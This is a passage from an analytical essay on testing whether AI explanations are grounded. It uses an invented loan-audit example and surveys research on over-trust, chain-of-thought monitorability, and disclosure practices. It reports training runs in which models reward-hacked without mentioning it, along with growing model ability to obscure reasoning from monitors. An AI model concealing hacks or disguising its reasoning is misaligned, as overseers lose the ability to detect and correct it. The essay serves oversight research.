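3. "The income mattered because the repayments would take 40% of it."
4. "The 40% mattered because I believed that the applicant would default."
5. "I did not want to lend money to someone who could not repay it. I wanted to be fair."

| Claim | Test | Result that would support it | Invented outcome |
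|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Income was low | Read the form, change the income, ask again | The description changes with the field | Passes |
| 2. Income decided it | Change only the income and rerun | Refusals become much rarer, and the model blames income only where it matters | Passes |
| 3. Repayments take 40% | Find the ratio with a probe and swap in another | The decision and the stated ratio both follow the swap | Passes |
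| 4. Believed in a default | Find the expected default with a probe and remove it | Refusals and the stated belief both become rarer | Fails |
| 5. Wanted to be fair | None as stated | None until someone defines "fair" | Untestable |

Anyone with the form can confirm the first claim. But a model that cited low income in every refusal would also be right about this applicant, so the auditors change the income field to £6,000 and ask about the income again. The model's description changes from low to comfortable, so it depends on the input.

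For the second claim, they rerun the original application 30 times and get 29 refusals. When they change only the income, to £6,000, they get 3 refusals. They also collect 40 refusals where a higher income makes no difference, because the applicants had recently missed payments on other loans. The model's explanation gives income as the reason in only 2 of these.

The form doesn't state the 40% figure, but the model could have calculated it from the form while explaining itself, whether or not it had done so when it decided. The auditors therefore use a probe to find the ratio inside the model and replace it with the value from an application where repayments take 10% of income. The model then refuses less often. In further runs, they make the same swap, leave the written refusal in place, and ask for the reason. The model now usually gives the ratio as 10%. Calculating it from the visible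 text would have produced 40%, so the explanation depends on the internal value.

For the fourth claim, the auditors train a second probe on applications for which the model, in separate conversations, had predicted either default or full repayment. Removing the direction the probe finds cuts refusals from 29 to 11, while removing random directions does not. The model apparently represented something like an expected default and used it to decide. But when the auditors remove that direction and leave the written refusal in place, the model states that it expected a default as often as before. The claim is therefore roughly true but ungrounded, because the model would have made it even without that representation.

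No test applies to the fifth claim as stated, but the auditors can test something narrower, such as whether applicants who differ only in name or postcode get the same decision. If the decisions differ, the claim is false in that sense. Matching decisions wouldn't show that a wish to be fair played any part, because the model might just ignore names. The last grounded claim is therefore the third, that repayments would take 40% of the income.

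### The claims that matter most are the hardest to test

Checking the first two claims requires only the form and some repeated queries. Checking the next two requires labelled examples for the probes and access to activations, which outside auditors of a closed model rarely have. It is unclear what the labelled examples would be for the fifth claim. Auditors can check a probe for income on forms where they know the income, but they have no applications on which they know that the model wanted to be fair. They could instruct it to be fair and record the difference, but that would measure the effect of an instruction.

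A regulator may still care most about the fifth claim, because a real disposition towards fairness would help predict decisions on applications that nobody has seen, while the second claim describes only one application. People who oversee more capable systems want to know about intent for the same reason. For example, they want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. Anthropic's activation readers sometimes suggested such a suspicion when the model had not voiced it. Auditors usually work out what a claim about intent implies about behaviour and test that instead, as with the names and postcodes. This is worth doing, but it covers only the situations that the auditors thought to try.

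The explanation could also mislead the regulator even if all five claims passed their tests. If the applicant's postcode had contributed to the refusal and the model never mentioned it, none of the tests in the table would reveal its influence. Models in the hint experiments often left out such influences. The auditors therefore have to edit the fields that the explanation omits as well as those it names.

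### What to infer from a claim that fails

An ungrounded claim is no evidence for what it asserts. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds after the claim = odds before × P(model makes the claim | it is true) / P(model makes the claim | it is false)

Suppose the auditors already think it 70% likely, from the model's record, that it has a disposition towards fairness. If the model writes "I wanted to be fair" after 95% of refusals whether or not it has the disposition, the probability stays at 70%. If it writes the sentence 95% of the time with the disposition and 80% without it, the probability rises only to about 73%. An ungrounded claim can still be true, and a claim the model would make equally often either way is not evidence against the disposition.

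A failed test does not show that the model is deceiving anyone. Deception ordinarily means representing one thing and stating another in order to mislead. In the invented audit, the model's stated belief in a default matched what the probe found, so there was no concealed belief. Even a false claim often has a simpler explanation than deception. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku falsely described carrying a 1 because explanations of sums in its training text describe doing so.

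Showing that the model was deceptive would take more evidence. The auditors might find that the postcode caused a refusal, and that the model mentioned the postcode in replies it expected only its developers to read but omitted it from replies it expected a regulator to read. Even then, they would have to rule out that the model had simply learned different styles for different readers. But failing to show deception doesn't establish that the model is honest, so the bank should not tell the regulator that the audit cleared it.

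The first three claims keep their support even though the fourth failed its test and the fifth could not be tested, because the evidence for them comes from edits and swaps and doesn't depend on the model's honesty. The bank can therefore tell the applicant that income decided the application. But it should be warier of untested claims, especially those that resemble the one that failed. If the model's stated belief about this applicant's default is ungrounded, its stated beliefs about other applicants' defaults probably are too.

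Karvonen and colleagues advise that system cards separate what a transcript shows from what only a tool revealed. This advice would suit such an audit. The bank could also label each claim as supported, failed or untestable.

### How people use explanations they cannot test

Most readers of an explanation cannot run any of these tests, so they decide how far to rely on the answer by reading the text. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies how well people do this when answers are sometimes wrong.

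In one experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles in which they inferred the missing panel of a pattern. They first answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing an AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 3.66 to 3.61. Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81 but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

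The second experiment divided 100 students into five groups. One worked alone, and the others saw an AI's answer by itself or with one of three additions: a written explanation from a language model, a heatmap, or the AI's probability for each option. The AI was right on six puzzles out of ten. A third experiment gave 80 students verbal reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with the same AI accuracy. "Recovery" means that a student rejected a wrong AI answer and chose the right one.

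| Task and addition | Agreed with a correct AI answer | Recovered from a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| LSAT, explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the puzzles, the rates of 16.2% and 37.5% represent 13 and 30 recoveries, each out of 80 opportunities. Recovery did not differ significantly across the four groups that had AI help (p = .055), despite the apparently large gap between these two rates. The comparison is also flawed because Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers that came with explanations, while a specialised puzzle-solving network supplied those that came with probabilities, and one system's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

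Overall accuracy differed less than recovery because students who saw probabilities corrected more mistakes but also rejected more right answers. Calculated as 0.6 × agreement + 0.4 × recovery, overall accuracy was 57.0% with explanations and 60.5% with probabilities.

On the LSAT questions, by contrast, explanations gave the highest agreement and the highest recovery, and accuracy reached 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for the AI's answer alone. Cohen and colleagues report a significant difference in recovery, but they give the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, so one may be a copying error. They suggest that words are better for explaining verbal arguments than for explaining shapes. A reader can check each step of a verbal argument against the question and may notice from a faulty step that the answer is wrong.

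An explanation used this way works as an argument, and it can help even if it is unrelated to how the model reached its answer. Grounding matters when the reader wants to know about the model, such as whether it will treat the next applicant the same way or whether it relied on something it should have ignored. The LSAT result is no reason to trust explanations for that purpose. Even on the LSAT questions, students left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

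Other experiments mostly support the finding that explanations can make people too trusting. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people relied on an AI more when it explained itself, that much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and that people's accuracy did not meaningfully change. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw written reasoning or after-the-fact explanations judged more of the AI's answers to be correct, even though they earned a bonus for each accurate judgement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no effect on people's confidence or on how much they said they relied on the AI. This is only a partial exception, because people's actual reliance may differ from what they report.

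*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a more useful effect from explanations that cited specific evidence from the question, which increased appropriate switching between a person's own answer and the AI's by 12%. The paper calls these explanations "grounded" because they cite that evidence, which is different from matching the model's computation. A reader can check them against the question without special access, just as a reader can check the first claim in the loan audit against the form.

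### Training can make the text less informative

A model's training affects whether its claims are grounded. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. In reward hacking, a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the task or the grading.

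Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that the frequency of hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning fell by 61% over the run, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the signs of hacking, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. The model's reasoning mentioned about 89 of the original 100, leaving about 11 unmentioned. By the end it would have mentioned about 80 of the 126, leaving about 46 unmentioned, roughly four times as many. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary of the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating much less.

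This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model, so the exact rates may not carry over to other runs. The penalty on the text is still the likely cause of the fall, because in a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start.

Developers can create this pressure without penalising the reasoning directly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that training usually rewards final answers that look good to a model of human preferences. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training that makes the answer look better can also change the reasoning. Developers who use written reasoning to find and fix flaws in their training tasks may also, over several training runs, end up favouring models whose reasoning reveals less.

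Terminal claims seem especially exposed to this pressure. If people prefer a model that states good intentions, training will reward "I wanted to be fair" regardless of what happened inside the network. The Google run concerned reasoning about shortcuts and did not test such statements, but the incentive is similar. There is also no form or test result that could be used to correct a claim about wanting.

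In OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), a model answers a request and then writes a separate confession about whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the confession only for its honesty, and admitting a violation does not reduce the reward for the answer, so the model has less to gain from hiding a shortcut. But someone or something has to judge whether the confession is honest. This is feasible when the model admits to altering a test file, because the judge can check the file. It is much harder when the model confesses to a motive, and a judge that rewarded plausible motives would train the model to give them whether or not they were true.

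### Reasoning that models do not write down

Written reasoning can also become less informative because the model needs less of it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects what three leading developers had disclosed by mid-October 2026. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" and could complete many more tasks with no written reasoning. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon's monitorability "more challenging compared to past models", though it described the reasoning as legible and informative. Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

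Two later studies found similar results. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues (2026) found in the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If so, the ability will probably keep growing even if developers never penalise written reasoning.

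A change in architecture could have a larger effect. A standard network can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before it has to produce a token, so a long calculation has to continue in the text. A looped network passes its activations through some of its layers repeatedly, so it can perform more steps before it writes anything. Press reports suggested that GPT-6 Astra works this way, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it.

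Developers also measure controllability, a model's ability to reshape or obscure its reasoning when it knows it is being monitored. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found this ability substantially higher in GPT-6 Astra than in the two earlier models it compared, and that Anthropic found a slight increase in Claude Mythos 5.1. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon no more able to do this than Gemini 3.1 Pro, after adjusting for the length of the reasoning. This offers limited reassurance because, as Cheng notes, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on controllability than any current model. A model that can disguise its reasoning does not necessarily do so, but overseers can no longer rely on models being unable to.

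### Is written reasoning still worth monitoring?

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez, Wu and colleagues argue that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a model in a way people can trust. They count a chain of thought as faithful only if its steps are sound, its conclusion depends on those steps, and it discloses everything relevant that influenced the conclusion. To test dependence, they propose replacing a step with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the step was irrelevant. Their definition is stricter than asking whether the text matches the process, because an accurate record of bad reasoning would not count as faithful.

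Part of their argument is that a network's architecture processes information along many paths at once, while text presents one step after another, so a single written account can capture at most one of those paths. Their examples include the two paths behind Claude 3.5 Haiku's "95". They also describe a hypothetical self-driving car whose vision system registers a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while its written reasoning reports no obstacles. Engineers who trusted the text would look for the wrong fault.

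An estimated 244 of 1,000 recent papers that use chain of thought also treat it as a way to interpret the model. The share was 38% among the 42 medical papers and 63% among the 27 papers on autonomous systems, though both samples are small.

The case for monitoring depends first on whether the text helps someone catch dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that an ordinary language model could detect reward hacking in coding tasks much better from a reasoning model's chain of thought than from its actions and outputs alone. The reasoning model often wrote explicitly that it planned to cheat. The paper did not settle whether such text is complete.

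Google DeepMind researchers tested whether models could hide their reasoning from a monitor and found that they struggled to. One model tries to solve a task while disguising its reasoning, and a second tries to catch it. A third reads transcripts of earlier attempts and writes better instructions for the disguise, so the result doesn't depend on whether the first model can invent a good disguise unaided. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) replicated the result with Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. These were the models of mid-2025, and controllability has recently increased, so the test needs to be repeated.

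*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that if a model cannot carry out a dangerous task without writing its reasoning down, a monitor that can read the text has a chance to catch the attempt, even if the text is not completely faithful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) accordingly measures whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything the model needed to reach its answer. It treats faithfulness as a separate property that needs its own tests.

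Both positions can be right, because the written reasoning has different uses. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues distinguish auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating an incident afterwards. Monitoring requires only some sign that something is wrong, but an investigator who wants to know why an incident happened needs the stated reasons to be grounded, so the objections that Barez and colleagues raise apply fully to investigations.

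For a monitor, the important asymmetry is between what a model writes and what it leaves out. Suppose that 10% of a model's solutions are hacks, and that the model never mentions hacking in an honest solution. At the silent rate from the start of Google's run, 11.2%, a solution with no mention of hacking is a hack 1.2% of the time:

(0.10 × 0.112) / (0.10 × 0.112 + 0.90) = 0.012

If hacks rise to 12.6% of solutions, and the share of hacks with no admission in the reasoning rises to 36.4%, then 5.0% of solutions without an admission are hacks, about four times the earlier figure. An admission is still as strong a sign of a hack as before. Overseers should therefore act on incriminating reasoning, but should not treat its absence as proof of good behaviour.

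### What outsiders can check

Outside overseers depend on what developers report. Davies and Bearman set out five conditions for monitoring a model's written reasoning to work. The reasoning must exist and be necessary for complex tasks, people must be able to read it, it must be faithful, a monitor must catch harmful behaviour in it, and reading it must add something beyond what the model's actions show. They looked for one indicator of each condition in the disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each indicator appeared in at least one company's disclosures, but no company had reported all five.

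Faithfulness is one of the gaps. Davies and Bearman want developers to report results from three kinds of test together (planted hints, edited reasoning steps and paraphrased reasoning), because each detects only some failures. No leading developer reports all three. Davies and Bearman also recommend running the tests both before and after the later stages of training, which would help reveal damage like that in Google's run.

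Publishing such results does not guarantee that a developer will act on them. OpenAI disclosed GPT-6 Astra's reduced monitorability and released the model anyway. The results are also hard for others to reproduce because they come mostly from developers' private tests. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving qualified outsiders the raw reasoning and relevant architectural details. Developers have reason to hesitate because competitors could train on the reasoning and, as Anthropic has warned, architectural details could leak.

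These faithfulness tests all work by changing text. In the loan audit, they could help check the claim that income decided the application. Testing whether the model's reports of the 40% ratio and the expected default depended on its internal state would also require access to its activations.
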